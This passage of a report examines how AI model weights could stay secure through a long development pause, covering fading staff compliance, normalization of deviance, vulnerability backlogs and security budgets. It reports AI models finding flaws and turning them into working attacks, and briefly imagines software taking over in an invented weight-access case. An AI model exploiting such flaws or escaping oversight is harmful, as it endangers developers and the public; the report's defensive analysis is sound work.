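Here f rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. At a perceived risk of 0.7, f is 0.9, and Kim wants to do about nine tasks every ten days. At 0.3, f is 0.1, and she wants to do about one every six days. So in the middle of the scale, a moderate change in perceived risk greatly changes how careful she wants to be.

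Kim's actual behaviour lags behind her preferred behaviour. In *The Role of Learning and Risk Perception in Compliance*, a fuller account of the model, Gonzalez and Sawicka assume that the gap between the two shrinks by 63% in about a week when she is picking up good habits, but in about a year when she is losing them. If she did seven tasks a week and her perceived risk suddenly fell to zero, she would still do nearly three a week after one year, and between one and two after two years. In the simulation her decline is slower, because her perceived risk also takes time to fall.

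As Kim does fewer tasks, the actual risk to the university rises. Once it passes a threshold, attacks have some chance of succeeding. The runs show a repeating cycle in which an attack succeeds, Kim quickly becomes careful again, and her care then slowly fades until another attack succeeds. For most of each cycle, she thinks the risk is lower than it is. In runs with better security technology, attacks succeed less often, but Kim has more time between them to lose her good habits.

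People often explain such a decline by saying that skipping a precaution saves effort immediately and usually causes no harm, so the habit grows. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner made this argument about the operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Gonzalez and Sawicka accept that people who skip a precaution and see nothing bad happen may wrongly conclude that it was unnecessary, but they attribute the decline mainly to fading fear. In their model, fear strengthens compliance for a while, and when it fades, people return to what they preferred all along. If Dörner is right, a developer should concentrate on making the secure way of working as quick as the insecure one. If fading fear matters more, the developer also has to keep staff aware of the danger.

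The model has little empirical support. The researchers chose its parameters by common sense, and in 2002 they could find no public case studies of security failures to compare it with. Companies tend to keep such failures secret. In the fuller account, they add that other explanations, including pressure to put output ahead of security, can produce the same general pattern, and that the available cases are too sparse to show how much each cause contributes. The one-year figure is therefore an assumption, not a forecast for month 12 of a pause. The simulation does show that compliance could fade without deadline pressure if people judge danger mainly by recent events.

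In the model, Kim becomes careful again after each attack because she learns that it succeeded. A developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights, so a theft might not make its staff more careful. News of a break-in at another company could do so, but probably only for a time. Gonzalez and Sawicka cite European consumers who avoided beef during reports of mad cow disease and went back to it when the coverage faded, although the risk had not fallen.

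### How much twelve quiet months prove

A quiet year is some evidence that the threat is low, but staff can easily read too much into it. Suppose a security team begins a pause believing that the monthly chance of a serious attempt to steal the weights is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After twelve months, the team has noticed no attempt.

If the team would notice every attempt, the chance of a quiet year is 0.9¹², or about 28%, on the first hypothesis and 0.99¹², or about 89%, on the second. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the first hypothesis a new probability of

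0.28 / (0.28 + 0.89) ≈ 24%

Now suppose the team notices only one attempt in five. The chance of noticing an attempt in any month is then 2% on the first hypothesis and 0.2% on the second, and the chance of noticing none all year is about 78% on the first and 98% on the second. A year without a noticed attempt therefore lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 45%, which gives the team little reason to prefer either hypothesis.

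| Months with no attempt noticed | Probability of the higher rate if the team notices every attempt | Probability of the higher rate if it notices one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 24% | 45% |
| 24 | 9% | 39% |
| 36 | 3% | 34% |

A team that notices one attempt in five would need more than five quiet years to become as confident as the team with better detection is after one. Even that assumes its ability to notice attempts stays the same. If analysts become less attentive, or if standing permissions make a theft look like ordinary work, each quiet month is weaker evidence than the last, yet the team may well grow more confident every month.

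People who have skipped a precaution may also conclude that they never needed it, even when attempts are so rare that a year without a theft is almost no evidence about whether the precaution works. Suppose serious attempts happen in 1% of months, and one in ten succeeds when researchers work under supervision. An optimist thinks supervision makes no difference, while a pessimist thinks five in ten would succeed without it. If the company drops supervision, the probability of a year without a theft is 98.8% on the optimist's view and 94.2% on the pessimist's. After such a year, someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should still give the pessimist's view a probability of 49%.

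NASA had a longer record of success, but it was still weak evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight, and Vaughan notes that this reinforced the belief that it was ready for routine operation. But if every flight had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, there would have been an 8% chance that all 24 would succeed.

A thief also chooses when and where to attack. Cold weather affected the shuttle's seals whether or not anyone had granted a waiver, but a thief who learns of seven unsupervised accounts will probably try to get into one of them. A weakness can therefore stay harmless for 18 months and become dangerous as soon as a thief finds out about it.

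### Evidence from AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that companies building frontier AI are prone to the same kind of drift. They describe their paper as the first sustained application of Vaughan's idea to these companies. It compares the Challenger disaster with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to handling minor faults with informal workarounds, and their practice had moved further from the written procedures. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

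The paper draws four mechanisms from these cases and from earlier theory, then looks for each in published research, company documents and press reports about AI developers. It does not discuss long pauses, so the last column below is an inference.

| Mechanism | How it works at AI developers, according to Barkett and colleagues | Likely effect of a long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle to a release | Weaker for launches, but pressure from costs and research remains |
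| False assurance from past success | Each uneventful release makes stricter standards harder to argue for | Stronger with every month in which nobody notices a theft |
| Structural secrecy | Concerns may not reach the people who make the decisions | Similar at first, worse if staff who know the reasons for the rules leave |
| Weak independent oversight | Developers write, apply and enforce most of their own rules | Similar unless outsiders gain access as a condition of the pause |

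The paper's boldest claim is that a developer can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those processes. In the invented case of the researcher's permission, the company approved and recorded every renewal, and an auditor who checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong until the software took over in month 14.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Their evidence about AI developers includes the resignations of safety researchers and repeated revisions of company safety policies. Both fit the theory, but they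 would also fit companies that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They also note that AI developers discuss these risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could show whether a developer is learning or normalizing deviance when it changes its safety policies, though they leave the analysis to future work. Researchers would collect successive versions of each developer's policies and classify every change. A company that is learning should change its rules in response to new information about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance should change them in response to competitors' moves and make them more permissive over time.

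*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) is more cautious and calls normalization of deviance at AI developers a hypothesis. It argues that one episode per company cannot show repeated acceptance of a broken rule, and that the available records cover too few decisions to test the idea. The objection is strong because repetition is part of what the term means. During a long pause, the developer could produce the missing record by logging every exception, and the reason for it, from the first month. Researchers could then check whether the developer approved exceptions after learning more about the danger or only after a period without incidents.

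### Hindsight and sensible rule-breaking

Critics can object that such accounts depend on hindsight. After a disaster, investigators start from the part that failed and trace the approvals that preceded the failure. Nobody traces the approvals behind the anomalies that turned out to be harmless. Vaughan stresses that many of the shuttle's parts had anomalies on every mission, so accepting some of them was a normal part of flying it. To estimate how dangerous it is to accept anomalies, researchers would need to know how many accepted anomalies never caused an accident, and studies of disasters don't provide that number. Vaughan's work therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a developer is to lose its weights after renewing a permission ten times.

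Some engineers objected before the Challenger accident, however, so the danger was not apparent only in hindsight. NASA staff were criticising the joint in the late 1970s. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident records that in July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill people. A paused developer should therefore take most notice of an exception when someone who understands the system has objected to it.

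Some rule-breaking is also sensible. A developer might require 20 engineers to keep access to the weights so that they can restore a product quickly if it fails. In a full halt there is no product to restore, and ignoring the rule makes the weights safer because fewer people can reach them. Staff who work around an impractical rule may also show that it needs changing. At Three Mile Island, according to Barkett and colleagues, operators dealt with routine faults informally because they could not treat every one as a possible crisis. If a developer refused all exceptions, staff might make them anyway and hide them.

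Adaptation and drift can look alike to the people involved, but the reason they give for an exception helps to tell the two apart. In the invented case, the head of security justified the first renewal by pointing to 30 days without an incident, which was very weak evidence that the exception was safe. The company might instead have built a tool that let the researcher run her experiments without being able to copy the weights. That would have reduced the risk itself, and the company could then have rewritten the rule to allow such access for everyone. When staff stop following a rule without changing it, they have more likely drifted than adapted.

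### Exceptions with an end date, an owner and an outside reviewer

The simplest remedy is to make exceptions expire. Software can withdraw a permission on a fixed date unless someone approves a new request. The request should explain why the original rule does not fit the case, without relying on the previous approval. Otherwise each renewal becomes the baseline for the next, as happened with the shuttle's seals. A company could also allow at most two renewals, after which it must end the access or openly change the rule. An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the exception. Barkett and colleagues argue that NASA had gradually reversed that burden, so that engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. Expiry dates interrupt research, but a delay of a few days probably does less harm during a pause than in the weeks before a product launch.

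Every exception should also have a named owner who is responsible for it, and it should expire when the owner leaves. In the invented case, the permissions would have lapsed when the head of security resigned in month 11, and each researcher would have had to explain to the new head why they still needed access.

NASA's experience suggests that giving an exception an owner and regular reviews is not enough. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, imposed the launch constraint in 1985, had the problem reviewed before each flight and waived the constraint every time. He was responsible both for the constraint and for getting the boosters ready to fly. A developer should therefore have renewals approved by someone who neither owns the exception nor benefits from it.

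A reviewer from outside the team can provide that separation, but only with independent access to information. Vaughan found that NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority. An external safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and heard only about problems that engineers had classed as serious. Managers won't report exceptions that nobody regards as exceptions any more, so a board committee or independent auditor reviewing access to weights should take the list of accounts directly from the company's systems and compare it with the original rule.

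Such a review also lets the developer measure decay before anyone steals anything. The developer can track how many exceptions are in force, how old they are, and how many have been renewed by managers without a new reason. In the invented case, the number of people with unsupervised access rose from none to seven in 18 months. That increase would be direct evidence of absolute decay, even if no intruder had tried to exploit the access.

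Regular reminders of the danger may also help. Gonzalez and Sawicka recommend giving them early, when people's sense of risk has just begun to fall. They also warn that staff will stop believing alarms if no attack ever follows, so they prefer that the organisation record, analyse and share minor incidents. A paused developer might, for example, report that someone kept access for six weeks after moving to another project, which would show staff a real weakness in their own company without exaggerating the threat.

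These remedies can wear off too. After the Challenger disaster, NASA opened its launch reviews to more engineers, began tracking every anomaly and set up a new safety office. According to Vaughan, the investigators of the Columbia disaster found that some improvements had not lasted and that programmes still funded the local safety offices that were supposed to check them. She attributes part of the reversal to budget decisions by the White House and Congress. A paused developer could be similarly tempted to cut a review that has found nothing wrong for a year.

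## Unpatched flaws and the backlog that builds during a pause

A developer can enforce every access rule and still lose its weights through a mistake in the software that checks passwords or moves files. Security staff call such a mistake a *vulnerability*, or flaw, and a change that corrects it a *patch*. *Patch debt* is the stock of known or findable flaws that a company has not fixed. It can grow during a pause even if the company writes no new code, because people and AI systems keep finding flaws in the code it already runs.

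### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher discovers that a file-transfer program will run any instructions hidden in a specially made message, and a developer uses this program on the servers that hold its withheld weights. Someone has to reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is, since many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. The finder then tells the program's maintainers, who design, test and release a patch. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* describes these steps and reports that a serious flaw takes around two weeks to patch on average. The developer still has to test the update on its own systems and install it.

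People who find a software flaw usually keep it secret for a while so that the maintainers can repair it. Anthropic has allowed 90 days, as has Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. The new limits cover flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026), and Project Zero will reach 30 days a year later. Attackers can study a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw, as ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* notes. A company that has not installed a patch may therefore be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

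Many flaws remain unpatched after they are found. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report, in 3,225 cases without an outside review | 5,087 |
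| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The totals do not show how many users had installed those patches.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

The known backlog changes each month by a simple difference:

change in backlog = flaws found − flaws fixed

A company that finds 400 flaws a month and fixes 400 has a stable backlog. The table shows how the backlog changes when one of those rates changes.

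| What changes | Found per month | Fixed per month | Effect on the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity falls by 20% | 400 | 320 | Grows by 80 a month, or 960 in a year |
| AI tools double discovery | 800 | 400 | Grows by 400 a month, or 4,800 in a year |
| Repair capacity doubles | 400 | 800 | An old backlog of 2,000 disappears in five months |

Waiting times grow with the backlog. If the company starts with no backlog and fixes the oldest flaws first, a flaw found at the end of the year will wait three months for a fix if repair capacity was cut (960 ÷ 320), or twelve months if discovery doubled (4,800 ÷ 400).

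The rate at which flaws are discovered could realistically double. According to ITPro, the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, although any one developer uses only some of the affected software. Anthropic's figures show a backlog growing in this way. By June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. By early November it had reported another 3,491 and maintainers had patched another 532, so the number outstanding had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports were probably mistaken, since outside reviewers had not checked all of them.

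Finding more flaws can also leave less time to fix them, because the same people often sort the reports and write the patches. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says a flood of reports caused some flaw-reporting programs to close, including one for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

The equation counts only flaws that someone has found. Finding a flaw moves it from a hidden stock to a known one but does not put it in the software, so the full account needs three lines:

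change in hidden flaws = flaws introduced − flaws found

change in known flaws = flaws found − flaws fixed

change in all flaws = flaws introduced − flaws fixed

On this account, the 20% cut in repairs is worse than the doubling of discovery, although it adds far fewer flaws to the known backlog. With the cut, 960 flaws that the company would otherwise have removed stay in the software. Doubling discovery doesn't change the total number of flaws, but the company learns about 4,800 more of them. It can then repair the worst ones first, or switch off the affected programs until it has a patch. It also has to protect its list of known flaws, which would show a thief exactly where to attack.

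### How a pause affects discovery and repair

A company that stops changing its software introduces very few new flaws, so each repair reduces the total. But a manager who freezes the software to keep an experiment repeatable, or to avoid breaking a system that few people still understand, may also delay patches. Outsiders will keep finding flaws in the frozen version.

Isolated clusters are harder to update. A server with no outside connection cannot download a patch, so staff have to inspect the update for tampering that could let an attacker in, carry it in on an approved device and install it by hand. They may do this only every few months. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur, and a long pause would let a developer move withheld weights into even stricter isolation. Most attackers could not reach a flaw in such a cluster,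 but a dishonest employee could still use it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, reports that tests of Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws even in well-guarded systems.

Modern software also relies on *dependencies*, which are programs and code libraries that other people maintain. Over two years, some maintainers will stop issuing patches for the versions that a frozen system uses. The developer must then move to a newer version, which may require changes to everything that relies on the old one. A fix that would take an hour in month 2 could therefore take weeks in month 24.

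Attackers often get in through dependencies. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces the company's annual study of data breaches, attributes 48% of breaches to third parties such as suppliers. Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. This reduces its exposure to other people's mistakes, but nobody outside Anthropic will find or repair flaws in the replacements.

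Repair capacity depends on who stays and what managers ask them to do. If one in five repair engineers moved to research during a quiet year, the backlog would grow as in the first row of the table. The Y-12 nuclear site had a similar problem with broken security equipment before its break-in. By contrast, when Anthropic delayed training in late 2026, it moved staff into security and other safety work.

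AI can also let the same number of staff fix more flaws. Anthropic says automating the security review of new projects saved most of the responsible team's time. In a full halt, a developer could remove many flaws without patching them by switching off software that served only customers.

### Why a raw count misleads

Whether a flaw endangers the weights depends on its severity (what an attacker could do with it) and its *reachability* (whether an attacker could get the affected code to run). Anthropic's dashboard lists a memory error in how LibreOffice, a set of office programs, imports certain drawings. It also lists one in the FreeBSD operating system that lets a stranger run code on a machine over the network without logging in. A server that only stores weights wouldn't need to open drawings, so the LibreOffice flaw hardly matters there. The FreeBSD flaw could be disastrous if the server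 ran that system with the affected service switched on.

A company with 2,000 unfixed flaws, of which 10 are serious and reachable, is therefore probably safer than one with 300, of which 30 are. The order in which a team fixes flaws also matters. Suppose that 80 of the 800 flaws found each month after AI doubles discovery are serious and reachable. A team that fixes 400 a month can fix those 80 first and still have most of its time left. After a year its backlog would be 4,800 flaws, none of them urgent.

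This works only if the team can tell which flaws are urgent, and the evidence on that is mixed. Security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic notes that these include flaws in code that attackers cannot normally reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, though curl may not be typical. The same article cites Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who examined 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. He counted 217 fixes, while Anthropic counted 629. Part of the gap may be fixes that maintainers released without announcing them.

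A team can also make a mistake by ignoring flaws below the top severity ratings. Attackers often combine several flaws in a *chain*, for example by using one to get into a machine and another to gain an administrator's powers. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five chains that an unreleased model found in major software. One took control of Linux machines without any action by the user. A minor flaw left unpatched since month 3 may complete a chain when someone finds another flaw in month 20.

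### Repair times and exploitation times

Most large surveys of repair times use the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of flaws that attackers have already exploited, which are the ones a company has most reason to fix. CyberScoop reports Verizon's results for more than 13,000 organisations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives further results from Qualys, a security company that supplied some of the data. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures attackers' speed as the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Mandiant's figure for 2018, and Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the latest one.

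| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of CISA-listed flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% in 2024 | 26% in 2025 |
| Median time to fix one fully | 32 days in 2024 | 43 days in 2025 |
| Share of cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% in 2024 | 35% in 2025 |
| Average time from patch to first attack | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days in the 2026 report |

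The negative figure means that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. It covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Patching still helps, even after attacks have begun. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before a patch existed and three more exploited afterwards. A company that installed the patch at once would have been safe from the later groups. Prompt patching therefore helps most against criminals who copy known methods and much less against intelligence agencies, which have the resources to find flaws of their own.

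Abbasi reports that companies closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year and that the median time to close one stayed at nine days. Verizon's median is much longer, probably because it measures how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on every affected machine. The backlog still grew, because the number of cases rose by more than the number of repairs. Over four years, cases linked to CISA's list rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35%, but their number rose about sixfold, from 31 million to 184 million.

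Abbasi concludes that no increase in staff or tools can close the gap and that companies need automated repair. Qualys sells automated repair products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. An AI developer near SL3 probably patches faster than the median company. The slowest repairs may matter more than the median, because a thief needs only one forgotten machine and about 9% of cases had no prospect of an early fix.

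Late patching can also leave intruders in a system, because a patch closes the way in without removing anyone who has already used it. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 122 days between break-in and discovery in espionage cases.

### Attackers with better tools

Software flaws have become the most common way for attackers to break into companies. They started 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon's researchers mostly blame slow patching, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). AI was probably not the main reason, and Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) does not count 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. But both studies cover 2025, and AI systems became much better at attacking software in 2026.

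The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, the institute found that the latest version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its ranges. A range without active defenders would be easier to break into than a real company, so the result does not show that the model could steal a developer's weights. It is still good evidence of relative decay, because later models succeeded against defences that had stopped earlier ones.

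Attacks have also become cheaper. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Attackers are also building their own tools. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google found an exposed server with software designed to research flaws and turn them into attacks. But Garrity says that attackers have exploited almost none of the flaws that Anthropic's programme has made public.

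A short calculation shows how much this could matter to the developer in the earlier example, which keeps installing updates within 30 days. The average number of flaws that an attacker can use at any moment is

new serious, reachable flaws per month × months that each stays open to attack

Suppose two such flaws come to light each month, and the developer installs every patch on day 30.

| Attackers' position | Days each flaw stays open to attack | Usable flaws at any moment |
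|---|---|---|
| They need 20 days to exploit a newly patched flaw | 10 | 0.7 |
| They need 1 day | 29 | 1.9 |
| They need 1 day, and AI tools double the number of flaws found | 29 | 3.9 |

An attacker would go from often finding no usable flaw to usually having several. The developer would have to install patches within six days to get back to 0.7. These figures also leave out flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Against those, the developer has to rely on isolation, monitoring and independent layers of defence.

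### Anthropic's 18,000 internal issues

Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's blog post *AI thinks different* quotes the passage and records his view that the number is typical of what AI is finding across the industry. The blogger agrees and adds that such flaws have turned up at companies that had already passed security audits and paid outsiders to look for weaknesses.

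The announcement is the best available evidence about undiscovered, unpatched flaws at an AI developer. A company that fixed 400 flaws a month would need almost four years to fix 18,000. Many of these flaws had probably been in the systems for some time, and neither Anthropic nor the outsiders who estimated its security level could take them into account until they were found. Other developers that have not searched as hard may have a similar number without knowing it.

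But the passage leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the danger:

- **Severity.** At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, The Decoder reports that 400 of 2,000 AI-found flaws were of high or critical severity. The same share of 18,000 would be 3,600, but Anthropic's share could be far lower, especially if an "issue" includes minor faults such as an outdated setting.
- **Period.** Fixing 18,000 issues in a year means 1,500 a month. Fixing them in three months means 6,000 a month, which would suggest a much greater capacity to keep up with new discoveries.
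- **Remaining backlog.** The figure covers issues that Anthropic both found and fixed. It gives no number for those it found and has yet to fix.
- **Independent check.** The passage mentions no outside confirmation of the count or the repairs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a large number, because Anthropic offers customers a code-review tool based on the methods it uses internally.

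The repairs improved security if even a small share of the issues could have helped a thief, but they are not evidence that few flaws remain. Evidence for that would come from another search that found few new ones.

### Whether old code becomes safer

Older evidence suggests that software left mostly unchanged becomes safer. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, over seven and a half years. In the final version, 61% of the lines of code dated from before the study began. People reported flaws in this old code less often as the years passed, as one would expect if it contained a limited number of flaws and developers were steadily removing them.

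A paused developer that freezes its code but keeps repairing it could improve in the same way, but the OpenBSD improvement was slow. The old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, so a developer working at that pace would still have more than half of its old flaws after a two-year pause. A fall in reports can also mean that people have stopped looking, or that they have found all the flaws their methods can detect.

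AI has made the last possibility much more important. Anthropic used Claude to scan nearly 6,000 Firefox code files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, most of which Mozilla had dealt with by version 148. The Decoder reports that a later model, Mythos Preview, then helped Mozilla find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, more than ten times as many vulnerabilities as the earlier model had found. Very little of Firefox's code can have been new after two versions, so the first search had probably missed most of these flaws.

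Claude has also found weaknesses in software from the OpenBSD developers. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some of the issues led to fixes in OpenSSH, their widely used program for logging in to remote machines. The pattern that Ozment and Schechter found may still hold for any one search method, but a better method can uncover a new set of flaws.

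A paused developer could estimate how many flaws remain by searching the same code twice with independent methods. Suppose one search finds 400 flaws, another finds 300, and 240 appear in both. The second search found 60% of the flaws that the first one did. If it also found 60% of all flaws, the code contains about 500, of which the two searches together have found 460. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same flaws, as two versions of one AI model probably would, so the developer should use models from different companies or pair a model with human experts.

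The withheld model may be the best tool for finding flaws. Anthropic found its five attack chains with an unreleased model, and a paused developer could use its own the same way, although someone would have to run the weights instead of leaving them in isolated storage. If only one developer stops, its rivals' models will keep improving, and attackers will eventually have tools that find flaws the paused developer's searches missed. If all the leading developers stopped training, search methods would improve more slowly, and frozen code might again yield fewer flaws each year, as it did at OpenBSD.

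## Security budgets when a model earns no revenue

A developer must pay the analysts, reviewers and engineers who protect a withheld model for as long as the pause lasts, even though the model earns nothing. A developer that only stops training still has income from its existing products, but one that stops selling frontier models has to rely mostly on its reserves, which might last about two years even at a company as rich as Anthropic. Managers may cut security long before the money runs out, because a model they cannot sell seems less worth protecting.

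### Income and costs under each kind of pause

Anthropic's accounts became public in October and November 2026, when the company offered shares for sale. The figures below come from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) and Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026), which draws on a broker's commentary.

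| Item | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Mint |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.95 billion | MarketWatch |
| Operating result, July to September | Loss of $567 million | Periodista Digital |
| Annualised revenue at the end of October | About $81 billion | Periodista Digital |
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 June | $131.7 billion | Mint |
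| Expected proceeds of the share sale, after fees | $84.6 billion | Observer |
| Payments due under contracts and leases, year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | Observer |

The 2026 results are unaudited, as interim accounts usually are, and the annualised figure only projects recent sales over a full year.

A training pause need not reduce current income. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that the company's existing models stay on sale during the delay. The table shows how much income those models provide, but it covers only sales from before November, when the training run had been due to start, so it cannot show how sales hold up during a pause.

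Sales would probably weaken during a long training pause. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A 13% fall from the October level would bring annual revenue below the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes under its contracts in the coming year. At a hypothetical decline of 5% a month, that would take three months.

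The developer would also save little by leaving its training computers idle. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* also reports contracts with SpaceXAI that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. At that rate, leaving all of that capacity idle for six weeks would cost about $4.3 billion, although a developer could use much of it to serve customers.

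In a full halt, Anthropic would face the same bills with hardly any sales to pay them. Its cash, investments and expected share proceeds come to about $216 billion. Based on the third-quarter figures, its costs other than computing are roughly $23 billion a year, excluding non-cash charges. Adding the contracts brings the first year's spending to about $93 billion, and at that rate the reserves would last about 28 months. They could last longer if Anthropic sold older models or rented out computers, or run out sooner if its contracts require larger payments in the second year.

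Other developers may have less time. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. OpenAI needed investors' money even with all its products on sale.

The security team would probably run short of money well before the reserves ran out. If Anthropic's board wanted to cut that $93 billion by 10%, it could not take the money from computing contracts it has no right to cancel. It would have to cut the remaining $23 billion, which includes security staff, guards and outside testers, by about 40%. Yet cutting security would save little. Using invented numbers, a security team of 500 people who each cost $1 million a year would account for about 0.5% of the total.

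| | Income lost | Bills that continue | When a shortfall could reach the security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Little at first, more as products age | Nearly all | After sales of ageing products fall |
| Release hold | Sales of the held model | All, plus extra testing | Only if the company had counted on the held model for much of its growth |
| Full halt | Nearly all | Computing contracts, remaining staff, guarding the weights | At the first round of cost cuts, possibly within months |

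### What Anthropic told investors about pauses

Anthropic warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The warning appears in the risk section of its registration statement, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The same section discloses the training delay. Anthropic published the statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

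TechCentral.ie quotes Anthropic as saying that safety measures in general "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". It also reports the company's statement that each new version of Claude has increased sales. So the income most at risk in a training pause is the growth that the next model would have brought.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If growth slowed, the company could run short of cash and become more likely to default under its financing agreements. Lenders might therefore demand spending cuts before it ran out of cash.

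Shareholders would find it harder to force such savings. Observer reports that Amodei and his six co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders can still feel pressure from the share price. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, but had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Other AI shares fell too, so the drop is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause.

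Companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* calls long lists common. The warnings show how Anthropic thinks a pause could hurt it, but they don't include estimates of how likely or how large the damage would be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Scripps News reports that he called the recent delays "costly" but gives no figure.

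### The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending

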